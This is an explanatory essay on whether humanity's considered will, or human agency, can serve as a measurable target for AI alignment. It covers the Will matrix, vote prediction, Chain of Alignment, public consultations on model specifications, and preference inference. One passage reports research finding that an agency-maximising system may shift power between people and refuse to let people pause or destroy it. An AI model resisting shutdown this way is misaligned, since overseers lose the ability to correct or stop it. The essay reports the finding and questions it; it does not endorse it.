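# The will of humanity and human agency as measurable targets for AI alignment

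## What is being proposed, and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on purposes that people hold, or would endorse on reflection. Much of the field works on how to give a machine any purpose at all, while a smaller literature asks which purpose to give it. Two proposals in that literature are unusually ambitious. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the most powerful systems steer the future towards the will of humanity, meaning everyone's considered preferences about how things should go. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that AI systems base their decisions on people's power to achieve their own goals, whatever those are.

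Suppose an AI system could run a country's power grid, hospitals and budget better than the people who run them now, and had to pursue some goal. That goal might be what humanity wants, or people's power to decide for themselves. Could either be expressed as a number that the system can raise without destroying what the number was meant to measure?

### The vocabulary, in a bottle factory

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded and named cybernetics, the study of control and communication, gave a simple example that illustrates most of the terms needed here. The owner of an automated bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The factory fills the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

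Suppose the factory can make 1,000 bottles a month, each bottle costs $1 to make and sells for $1.50, and customers buy 1,000 a month for six months and then none. An *alignment target* is what designers intend a system to promote or respect, which here is the owner's instruction to produce as much as possible. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, such as one point per bottle. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "run the line at full speed whatever is in the warehouse" or "stop when the orders stop". The *return* is the reward added up over time. Over twelve months the full-speed policy has a return of 12,000 and the stopping policy 6,000, so a system that maximises return runs the line all year.

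The owner's *true objective*, the thing the owner cares about whether or not anyone can write it down, is money. Either policy brings in $9,000 of sales. Running all year costs $12,000 and loses $3,000, while stopping in time costs $6,000 and makes $3,000. The bottle count was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and for six months it was a good one, since every bottle added a point and fifty cents. After that every bottle added a point and lost a dollar. (The tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone uses it as a target is known as Goodhart's law.)

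Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought it likely that learning machines would one day help to program nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what a country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. His evidence that machines could escape their makers' control was modest by present standards: a checkers program that clearly outplayed its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. His general warning has lasted. If people start a machine and cannot step in before it has finished, he wrote, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

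Readers tend to remember the end of Wiener's sentence and forget the "if" clause, which limits it to machines that act too fast and too irreversibly for anyone to correct. One response is to give the machine the right purpose, and the will of humanity is a candidate. Another is to make sure that people never lose the ability to step in. A target of human agency tries to write something like that ability into the purpose itself.

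### When nobody can write the reward function

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about grief or tax law, so chatbot developers had people supply the reward function indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer, and can then score answers that no person has read. Developers then train the chatbot further to write answers that score well, with a penalty for changing its answers too much from those it gave before this training.

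*How to specify an alignment target*, an essay from the blog Working Through AI, uses Anthropic's early work with RLHF to show how much of a target can be left implicit in the training process. The essay splits the making of a target into three steps: a rough idea, a detailed specification that the public can debate, and an encoding that a training process can use. Anthropic began with the idea of a helpful and harmless assistant and went straight to the encoding without writing a specification. Crowd workers ranked answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the models that learned from those rankings had first been trained on preference data from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits. In effect, this mixture of data defined "harmless". Anthropic later added a constitution, a written list of principles that outsiders could dispute.

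Konya and colleagues count RLHF as a crude way of measuring people's will. It captures only which outputs they want a model to produce, because the reward model scores the answer and not its effects. A system that targets the future of humanity has to account for those effects too.

### What a system could be aligned with

Phrases like "what people want" cover several things that differ in practice. Philosophical work on alignment distinguishes at least six. For example, a woman might tell a system to get her the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday.

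- If the target is her instructions, the system does what she said, and books a route with three changes that lands on Sunday.
- If it is her intentions, the system does what she meant, and finds something cheap that gets her there for the weekend.
- If it is her revealed preferences, the system goes by her behaviour. She paid for extra legroom on her last five trips, so it pays for legroom, although she has been trying to save.
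- If it is her informed preferences, the system does what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. She hasn't heard about Friday's strike, so it books Thursday.
- If it is her interests, the system does what is good for her. She had surgery last week and shouldn't fly, so it books nothing.
- If it is values, the system does what it ought to do by the standards of a person or a society. The cheapest fare is a student fare, she isn't a student, and it won't lie for her.

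None of these is safe to adopt whole. Following instructions literally leads to the bottle factory, and intentions can be foolish or cruel. Many different reward functions fit the same observed behaviour, so a person's actions rarely settle what she wanted, and people who have been deprived all their lives often learn to ask for little. A fully informed person can still want to hurt someone. An account of interests doesn't settle how to trade one person's good against another's. People disagree about values for respectable reasons, and a system that enforces one moral doctrine imposes it on everyone who holds another.

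The will of humanity sits between revealed and informed preferences on this list. Konya and colleagues start from Thomas Hobbes, who defined the will as the last appetite or aversion in deliberation before a person acts. They extend this from single acts to all possible futures. On their account, a person's will consists of the preferences that come out of deliberation, concern the future and are strong enough to move the person to voluntary action. This excludes what someone lingers on while scrolling mindlessly through a feed, but includes considered wishes based on a mistake. Their example is a voter who opposes a tax law because she believes it will raise her taxes, when it would in fact lower them. Her opposition is part of her will even though she would drop it if she knew better. Konya and colleagues propose to record the will of humanity in a Will matrix, a table with a row for each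 person and a column for each statement about the future.

Human agency, meaning people's ability to form goals, choose among real options and bring about what they choose, is harder to classify. It is closest to interests, since most lists of what makes a life go well include some measure of autonomy. But a system can promote a woman's agency mostly without a view about what is good for her, which it would need to promote her interests. If she is choosing between Lisbon, Porto and staying at home, the system keeps all three options open. Agency therefore appeals to people who doubt that a machine could ever infer people's wishes correctly. Researchers also already have ways to start measuring it, such as empowerment, which expresses how much a person's actions can determine later states.

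### From agency to will

*How to specify an alignment target* points out that whoever sets the target holds the power. At present that is mostly the companies that train the models, under some legal and cultural pressure. Konya and colleagues argue for the will of humanity as the target because they object to anyone short of humanity having that power.

Konya and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that humanity should keep and expand its agency so that it can choose the future it wants. They tell readers who would rather hand the future to a superior machine that they can stop there. They define a system's target as the spread of futures it aims to bring about. Whoever picks one target for every powerful system, or for a single all-powerful one, more or less picks humanity's future, so if humanity ought to choose its own future, it has to pick that target. The will of humanity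 is the set of futures people want enough to act on. A system that pursues this will therefore pursues what humanity would pursue for itself if it could, and any other target risks overriding it. Konya and colleagues conclude that the will may be the only universal target that "necessarily preserves and expands humanity's agency".

The premise is widely attractive, and the point about who holds the power seems right, but the last step doesn't follow. The systems could pursue exactly the futures people would have chosen without people having done any choosing. A care home that serves a resident the dinners she would have ordered, but never shows her a menu, satisfies her will about dinner without giving her any say over it.

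Konya and colleagues offer a decent reply to this in another context. They hold that a will can be read only through deliberate, voluntary actions whose effect on the future everyone understands, such as votes that really count. A system that keeps taking such readings keeps giving people choices, which works for as long as people want to choose. But suppose that nine in ten people, after long and honest deliberation, want a machine to take all political decisions permanently. People do tire of deciding things, and a machine with a good record would make the offer tempting. A system that follows the will of humanity should then arrange this, even though the premise that humanity should keep and expand its agency implies that it should refuse. Because the target can contradict the reason for choosing it, the word "necessarily" is too strong.

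The gap widens over time because the ideal policy in the 2023 paper ranks each action by adding up, without limit, how well the futures it leads to fit the will of humanity at the moment of acting. The system can measure that will again before its next action, but if an action is irreversible, people who are born later or change their minds can no longer affect it. An appendix sketches a version that also gives weight to past wills and expected future ones. This reduces the problem but creates another, because the system's actions now help shape the wills it scores them against. *Position* (2024), subtitled *Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*, addresses this weakness. It discusses how human intent can be manipulated and argues that even truthful, intent-aligned systems are not enough, so long-term agency may need a separate and explicit place in what a system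 optimises. The paper offers an argument and a formal definition rather than evidence from deployed systems, but it does identify long-term agency as something that the will of humanity alone does not protect.

Following a group's average will can reduce its total agency, and the whole loss can fall on a minority. Suppose a town of ten people rates the statement "only members of the main church may hold a trade licence". The seven who belong to that church rate it +1, and the other three rate it −1. The average is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, so a system that follows the average, as in one of Konya and colleagues' toy derivations, adopts the rule. Suppose also that we measure agency by counting the trades open to each person. Before the rule, each person had eight, which makes 80 in total. Afterwards, the seven members still have eight each, but the other three have two each, which makes 62.

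Konya and colleagues could answer that they never endorsed averaging, since they take no position on the right aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's wishes into one ranking. A rule that gave the three a veto would save them, but the protection would come from the veto rather than from the will of humanity itself. The town's two groups have opposite goals, which illustrates co-author Aviv Ovadya's worry, in a signed appendix, that talk of aligning the future with humanity's will suggests a single body with a coherent set of goals.

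A more hostile critic would drop the will of humanity as a target altogether. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argues that human preferences, even coherent and locally legitimate ones, often drive societies towards dysfunction and collapse. It would give AI the fixed objective of competence, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing preferences would count only where they respect those limits. The worry is fair, and deliberation probably removes only part of it, since people can think hard and still want something ruinous. But someone has to choose the limits, and requiring lawfulness would not have helped the three people in the town once their neighbours had passed the rule.

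The conflict can also arise because people want less power than they have. A gambler puts his name on a casino's exclusion list, and a fishing village closes its own lake for two years. A measure with a long enough horizon might count both as gains, because a solvent gambler and a village with a restocked lake have more options later. It is less clear what to do when a system refuses to stop. Heitzig and Potham expect a system that manages human power to hesitate before making irreversible changes and to ask for confirmation. They also report that it may move power from some people to others, and may sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, since they arise only where they raise the total of human power. Their evidence so far comes from analysis of simple situations and an experiment in a small grid world.

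That total may be little comfort to someone who wants to switch the machine off, when it stays on for the sake of what people will be able to do later. Will and agency are therefore separate targets. They often coincide, but a designer who cares about both has to decide which takes priority when a majority votes to give up voting, or when people want to switch off a machine that adds to their power.

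## Measuring the will of humanity

Before an AI system could follow the will of humanity, someone would have to turn that will into data. Konya and colleagues extend Hobbes's definition of will from single acts to all possible futures, because machines and organisations amplify what one body can do, as when a finger on a button launches a rocket. They define the will of humanity as the set of everyone's individual wills. They considered including only wishes that are coherent or that groups arrive at together, but thought it ethically dubious to exclude part of anyone's will by definition. The set is therefore full of conflicts, and someone must choose an aggregation rule before it can be used to make decisions.

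### The Will matrix

In the Will matrix, the entry wᵢⱼ records how well item *j* fits the will of person *i*. An item can be anything that describes a possible future, such as a sentence, a passage of scripture or a virtual tour of a redesigned city. Suppose five people in a town rate two sentences about the future from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for).

| | "The main street is quiet" | "Driving across town takes longer" |
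|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 0 |
| Pensioner | 1 | −0.5 |
| Student | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baker | 0 | −0.5 |
| Taxi driver | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Each possible future then gets a score for each person, found by multiplying the person's rating of each sentence by how well the future fits that sentence and adding the results. Suppose the town closes the main street to cars, and this future fits the sentence about quiet at 0.8 and the sentence about driving at 0.9. The pensioner's score is 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.35, and the taxi driver's is 0 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.9.

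The full matrix would keep changing. Every birth adds a row, and Konya and colleagues leave open whether a death removes one. People change their minds, and there is no limit to the number of items. A table also doesn't record people's reasons. Someone may oppose nuclear reactors only because she believes they cause cancer. The matrix has separate entries for her opposition to reactors and her more basic wish that people not die slowly and painfully, but nothing connects them, so correcting her belief about reactors wouldn't change either entry until someone asked her again. Konya and colleagues suggest that a network of linked items might eventually have to replace the table.

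### Which acts count as evidence

Under Konya and colleagues' rule, only deliberate, voluntary acts whose effects the person understands can fill in the matrix. In their design, a person sees an item describing a possible future and three buttons, which make that future more likely, make it less likely, or change nothing. An ordinary opinion poll doesn't qualify because nothing happens as a result of the answers. Elections qualify, and they think online consultations can too. Taiwan, for example, used Polis, a platform where people post short statements and vote on each other's, to help settle its rules for ride-sharing. Purchases only partly qualify, because people buy many things without thinking and a purchase shows only what someone wants to own or use.

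The buttons have to do what people believe they do, and an appendix shows when they do. Suppose an AI system can take one of two actions, each of which would bring about a different item. When a person presses the button in favour of one item, her entry for it and the total for the matching action both rise by some amount *c*, while the total for the other action stays the same. Her click therefore makes the future she wants more likely as long as *c* is greater than zero and at least one system acts on the matrix.

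That last condition makes the matrix hard to pilot. Until a system uses it, the matrix is an opinion poll, and it begins to measure humanity's will only once something powerful acts on it. By then it would be late to discover that the measurements were bad. People also have less reason to deliberate as the electorate grows, since one click among 8 billion hardly changes anything, even though the rule depends on deliberation.

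### How much of the matrix people could fill

Konya and colleagues roughly estimate how much evidence of this kind humanity could produce. Suppose each of 8 billion people contributes one item, so the matrix has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns. Suppose also that everyone has a connected device and makes considered judgements day and night for a year, at ten seconds each. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each person could make 3.15 million judgements, which would fill about 0.04% of their row. Finishing the row would take around 2,500 years, or more than 30 lifetimes.

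The difficulty comes from the size of the group. If 300 people contribute one item each, each person can judge all 300 in 50 minutes. Doubling the population doubles the number of items each person has to judge but not the time they have, so the share they can judge halves.

Somebody therefore has to decide which entries to ask about. Konya and colleagues think a parliament should ask mostly about matters on which people might agree, since it passes few laws and each one lasts. They think an AI system that takes millions of different actions should also learn about divisive items, because items that everyone likes don't show where acceptable behaviour ends. Software can also choose each person's questions by working out which answer would most reduce uncertainty about the rest of the matrix.

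### Predicting the missing entries

Online consultations already face a small version of this problem. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) notes that most participants never vote on most statements, and that some groups may cast many more votes than others, which biases the totals. Platforms respond by predicting the missing votes.

The simplest methods find people who have voted like you and assume that you would vote like them on the remaining statements. Factorisation methods give each person and each statement a short list of numbers, and adjust the lists until they reproduce the known votes. If the baker's list is (1.2, −0.5) and a statement's list is (0.8, 1.0), multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46. The logistic function converts that into a 61% chance that she agrees. STUMP, introduced by Konya and others in 2022, starts from a language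 model's numerical representation of each statement, so it uses the wording as well as the votes to make predictions. Another method is to show a chatbot how someone has voted so far and ask it to guess their next vote.

Predicting most individual votes correctly doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the group. If 80 people in 100 support a proposal, a program that guesses "agree" for everyone is right 80% of the time but makes the group look unanimous. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) tested whether real methods make this kind of mistake. They used consultations from three platforms, including four new consultations with nearly 90,000 participants and over a million votes. They hid some of the votes, had each method predict them, and checked the individual predictions as well as the approval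 rates and voting blocs calculated from the completed vote tables.

The methods that predicted individual votes best often distorted the overall approval rates. Across methods and consultations, accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in how many statements had a statistically plausible approval rate. No method produced plausible rates for 95% of the statements in any consultation. Lequeu and colleagues also measured, for each statement, the error in the approval rate of the group with the largest error. The best method on this measure had an average error of about 22 percentage points. Some of that may be noise, since each group had a limited number of hidden votes to compare against, but an error close to that size could turn a group's opposition into support. STUMP gave the best compromise between accuracy and low distortion.

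When Lequeu and colleagues gave the methods more votes per person, individual predictions improved and the errors for groups shrank, but the share of plausible approval rates hardly changed. They suspect that the way the methods work is part of the reason. They tested only one chatbot-style model, the small Qwen3-8B, and only on three consultations, so a much stronger model might do better. The number of predictions required would still be a problem. They didn't test the chatbot-style model on their largest consultation, which had 54,000 participants, because it would have needed 250 million predictions. Konya and colleagues estimate that the Will matrix has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

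Prediction also conflicts with the rule about evidence. A predicted vote isn't anyone's deliberate act, and if people can fill only 0.04% of the matrix in a year of doing nothing else, almost all of it would be prediction. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that these entries are extrapolated rather than observed. They propose testing predictions against votes that weren't used to make them, and showing people the votes the program has cast for them. Letting people correct those votes would bring the matrix closer to a record of will, although nobody could check more than a tiny part of their row. A claim such as "62% of humanity supports this" would also lack a margin of error until somebody solves what *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* calls the confidence problem, because there is no established way to calculate one for totals that include predicted votes.

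### From the matrix to an action

Suppose the matrix existed anyway. Konya and colleagues' ideal policy chooses the action *a* with the largest value of

Σ over future times τ, Σ over possible states *x*: P(*x* at τ | the world now, *a*) × φ(*x*, *w*)

Here *w* is the Will matrix at the moment of acting, and φ(*x*, *w*) measures how well a state of the world *x* fits that matrix. P is the probability that the world will be in that state at time τ if the system takes the action. If closing the main street has a 70% chance of leading to a future that scores 0.6 and a 30% chance of one that scores −0.4, its expected alignment is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.3. If keeping the street open is certain to score 0.2, the system closes the street.

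The formula repeats this for every later moment, without end, and adds up the results. If closing the street scores 0.3 every year forever and keeping it open scores 0.2, both sums are infinite and the policy can't rank them. An appendix to the 2023 paper offers a version that gives less weight to later years, on the ground that people may care less about them. This also makes the totals finite. If each year counts for 90% of the one before, the totals are 3 and 2, so closing the street ranks higher.

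No machine can list every possible state of the world, so Konya and colleagues also sketch a calculation that existing language models can carry out.

1. A language model reads the situation and a proposed action, and writes a description of the likely effects.
2. A language model compares that description with each item and gives a score from −1 (the effects contradict the item) to 1 (they bring it about), with 0 for unrelated.
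3. An aggregation rule reduces each column of the Will matrix to one public weight between −1 and 1.
4. The system multiplies each item's weight by its score and combines the results, for example by adding them up.

The system repeats this for every action it is considering and takes the one with the highest total. The method reduces each action's possible futures to a single description, so it can miss unlikely outcomes. If an action will probably go well but has a 1% chance of poisoning the river, the river may not appear in the description. Konya and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to try the method with a handful of items on a few chatbot answers to questions about subjects such as abortion and drug use. These toy tests show that 2023 models can carry out the steps, but they don't establish that the totals mean anything.

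### What repetition does to the total

The addition in the last step counts a wish twice if two items express it, and this can change the result even without a clever machine to exploit it. In the town, the public weights are 0.5 for the quiet street and −0.4 for slower driving, and closing the street scores 0.8 and 0.9 on them. The total is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, so the system slightly favours closing it. Now somebody adds the item "car trips through town get slower", and all five people rate it exactly as they rated the item about driving. The total becomes 0.40 − 0.36 − 0.36 = −0.32, so the system now opposes closing the street, although nobody's wishes have changed.

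The answer still flips if we take an average instead of a sum, from 0.02 before the new item to about −0.11 after it. Repetition would be common even if everyone were honest, because people who share a worry tend to write it down separately. The worry then gains weight from the number of versions as well as from the votes on each one. A taxi company that understood this could deliberately submit forty versions of the same worry.

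A program could merge items that mean the same thing, but many overlap only in part. "Driving takes longer" and "deliveries arrive late" are different complaints with a common cause, and it isn't clear whether they should count as one objection or two. Konya and colleagues suggest collecting items with questions that draw out statements as different from each other as possible, which should reduce the repetition. They list the combination of items as an open problem, and note that existing work on combining people's preferences doesn't directly cover it. As long as it stays open, whoever writes the items or decides which ones to merge has a good deal of power over the result. (A capable system could also exploit flaws like this one deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

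### Will power in watts

That calculation scores one action at a time. For the world as a whole, Konya and colleagues propose a physical measure called will power, the rate at which humanity uses energy in accordance with its will. Human bodies together use about 1 terawatt (a trillion watts) and civilisation uses about 20, so they expect will power to lie between the two. They assume that 60% of a liberal democracy's energy is used as its people want, compared with 30% in an electoral democracy, 15% in an electoral autocracy and 10% in a closed autocracy. They also divide the world's energy among countries by population and assume that half of the energy used by people's bodies serves their will. This gives an estimate of 4.6 terawatts, which they round up to 5, or about a quarter of the energy humanity uses.

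They then use that share to compare policies. If the share starts at 25%, it rises to 35% when another 10% of existing energy use is brought into line with people's will. To raise it as much, new power stations that serve people's will must add about 15% to the world's supply.

The percentages are guesses, so the result mostly reflects an opinion about how responsive each kind of government is. Dividing energy by population distorts the result further because, according to Konya and colleagues' figures, most developed countries use over 200 gigajoules per person a year, against a world average of about 76.

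Measuring in watts also ignores how much a use of energy matters. Signing a peace treaty takes far less energy than heating a swimming pool. The measure can also fall when people get what they want with less energy. If the people behind the 5 willed terawatts insulated their homes and halved their energy use while staying just as warm, the willed share would drop from 5 out of 20, or 25%, to 2.5 out of 17.5, or 14%. Konya and colleagues present energy as a proxy that doesn't capture every kind of impact, and it is unclear what decisions anyone should base on it.

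### Chain of Alignment

A year later, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues ran a more serious test in *Chain of Alignment* (2024), on the much narrower subject of how chatbots should answer questions about mental health. They wanted to separate what people want from their beliefs about how to achieve it. A man who rates chatbot answers to someone in crisis may want that person to survive, but wrongly believe that blunt advice works best. If he rates the blunt answer highly, his rating misrepresents his will. They therefore had the public choose the objectives and had experts work out which chatbot behaviour would achieve them.

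The process covered three kinds of question, from general queries to emergencies. Around 300 Americans discussed the subject online and wrote more than 1,000 statements about outcomes to seek or avoid and values to respect. Each statement received only about 10 votes, so a program predicted the remaining votes, about 97% of the total. GPT-4 turned the statements that had support across demographic groups into draft objectives, such as "The user avoids impulsive actions". Seven mental health experts refined the drafts, and around 300 other Americans voted on them. An objective passed if it had the support of more than 75% of people overall and more than 66% of the group that favoured it least.

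Support for the final sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, with a margin of error of 2 points. It was at least 92% in every group. An earlier project that asked the public to support a whole policy on the same subject reached 76%.

The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question, such as that the chatbot should acknowledge a user's distress immediately. They judged whether each rule would help or hinder each objective, and a rule's weight was its average net benefit. GPT-4o graded how well an answer followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and the answer's score was the weighted average of these grades. For example, an answer graded 1 on a rule with weight 0.6 and −0.5 on a rule with weight 0.2 scores (0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.625.

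To check the scores, experts rated 65 chatbot answers directly against the objectives. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.841 with the scores, where 1 is a perfect match. About 96% of the time, the score would rank an answer the experts rated as serving the objectives above one they rated as working against them. The weights mattered little, since treating all the rules equally gave a correlation of 0.833.

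This is good evidence that a list of rules can reproduce expert judgement on questions like these. The evidence about public will is weaker. Near-unanimous support is partly a result of the process, which removes objectives that divide people, and few people object to a chatbot that discourages impulsive acts. Konya and colleagues also assume that public support for every objective is close to complete, which lets them drop the public's weights from the formula and use only the experts' weights. That does little harm when everyone agrees, but on abortion or immigration, most of the difficulty would be in determining the public's weights.

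*Chain of Alignment* also leaves open whether the method would work outside the United States. Its sample was not representative of US adults either. In the sample, 29% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a national survey, and 6% were Hispanic, compared with 19% of US adults. The experiment also did not train a chatbot to raise its score, which is what a reward function is for. A score that matches expert opinion on 65 ordinary answers may stop matching it once a system has learned to produce answers that score well.

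### Public input at AI companies

Some projects have gone further and used public input to change a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues gathered principles for a chatbot's constitution from the public and aligned a language model with them. *Chain of Alignment* objects that such principles can be vague. If the constitution tells a model to choose the response with the most good qualities, the model decides what is good, which shifts some of the public's power to the model. Specific rules limit the model's discretion, but experts then do more of the work.

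A year later, OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

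OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model then looked for changes to the document that would reduce these disagreements. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that all participants had to read English, that the company chose the prompts, and that nobody went back to ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. The 80% figure also depends on how one of OpenAI's models interprets a document that leaves a lot open.

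This is a weak measurement of will under Konya and colleagues' rule about evidence, because OpenAI could set the result aside, so a participant's ranking had no definite effect on the future. OpenAI had reasons to hold back. Participants saw only single conversations, and a rule that looks harmless in one conversation might allow political manipulation across millions. But if OpenAI decides when the public has misjudged the consequences, the public is only giving it advice.

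The exercises of 2026 have improved the data more than they have increased the public's power over the outcome. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected the public's rankings of answers to contested prompts, together with rubrics, written criteria that show why people prefer one answer to another. Scores based on the rubrics predicted rankings that had not been used to produce them. The rubrics partly record people's reasons, which the Will matrix leaves out. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied widely. This makes it doubtful that the near-unanimity in *Chain of Alignment* would extend to contested subjects.

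OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), a proposal from outside the companies, suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions for AI models. Developers who wanted federal contracts would have to train models on one of them. The council fits the rule about evidence much better than a survey does, since its members would deliberate, vote and know what their votes would do. But it would measure very little of humanity's will, because 100 people from one country would be choosing among documents that others had written.

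## Working out what people would want if they knew more

Even a complete and accurate Will matrix would record people's mistakes. Konya and colleagues give the example of a voter who opposes a tax law that would save her money. Irrelevant details also affect what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. Haste and a lack of options can also affect what people want. A girl in a village without a secondary school may sincerely say she wants to stop studying at twelve, but want something else a year after a school opens.

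An AI system can give people what they asked for and still leave them worse off by their own standards. Researchers have tried to avoid this by inferring what people want from their behavior, and by working out what they would want if they learned more and reflected for longer.

### Learning a person's wishes by working with her

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behaviour, assumes that she was pursuing something competently, and looks for a reward function that her behaviour would maximise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with building a helpful robot this way. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee for itself. The method also assumes that she does the task as efficiently as possible, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would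 slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. In each round, the human and the robot see the state of the world *s*, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward, R(*s*, human's action, robot's action; θ). The parameter θ describes what the human wants. She knows its value, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The robot always aims to increase her reward, but it has to find out what she finds rewarding.

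In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, uses the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Her own items are worth 0.02 less to her than two staples would be, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

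The human player teaches without being told to, because both players share her reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. Robots lost less reward after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations by an expert who just pursued her own reward. Both players were programs, so this doesn't tell us how well people would teach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a much faster way to solve these games, which also made it possible to relax the assumption that the human is rational.

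The robot still needs a model of how the human's choices depend on what she wants. If it sees the voter oppose the tax law and assumes that she understands the law, it will conclude that she likes paying tax. To avoid this, it has to know which of her choices are mistakes.

### Three players who make the same moves

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing a person's behaviour, for however long, is not enough to determine what she wants. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents her wants, and a planner *p*, which turns them into behaviour and includes all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(R). Recovering R from it is like trying to identify two numbers knowing only that their product is 12, since they could be 3 and 4 or −3 and −4.

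A hypothetical card player, Ruth, always bets on a high card and folds on a low one. Three explanations fit her play perfectly.

| | Reward with a high card | Reward with a low card | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational player | Bet 1, fold 0 | Bet 0, fold 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Player who always errs | Bet −1, fold 0 | Bet 0, fold −1 | Takes the lower reward |
| Player with no preferences | Bet 0, fold 0 | Bet 0, fold 0 | Follows a fixed habit |

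Ruth may be a rational player, a player who errs in everything, or a player with no preferences. All three explanations predict the same move in every hand, so watching more hands won't help. But they have different implications for a robot that takes over her seat. It should copy her if she is rational, do the reverse if she errs in everything, and make any move at all if she has no preferences. Asking Ruth doesn't help by itself either, since her answer is more behaviour, and a player who errs in everything would also give the wrong answer. Without assumptions about her rationality, the robot can't even limit the damage. Whatever it does, its result will be at least half as bad as the worst possible case under some reward function that fits everything it has seen.

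When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program must reproduce Ruth's play, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of that play. The three explanations in the table are close to this minimum, because each consists of the description plus a line or two of code. Turning the rational player into the player who always errs takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner.

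A friend of Ruth's might say that she wants to win money but plays too cautiously when she is tired. That explanation is probably longer than the useless ones, since it has to specify how tiredness affects each decision. Real biases contain a lot of such detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the friend's explanation is longer, someone who prefers simple explanations would pick the useless ones over it. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step only as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. But even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to choose between the friend's explanation and its mirror image, in which Ruth wants to lose money and is bad at it.

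So researchers have to add an assumption. The most common is that people are noisily rational, choosing an option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of *c*). If betting is worth 2 to Ruth, folding is worth 1 and β is 1, she bets about 73% of the time, and with a larger β she bets more often. A negative β would describe someone who tends to pick the worse option. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β is positive, which they could not have inferred from Ruth's play. The assumption is sensible but crude, because it treats mistakes as random. A man who stays up until two every night and regrets it every morning makes the same mistake each time, so a researcher using this model would infer that he prefers to stay up.

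*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Mistakes should then be more common in hard or rushed decisions, so a system can give more weight to choices people made slowly. According to the paper, this may be enough to exclude the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier considered a version of the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

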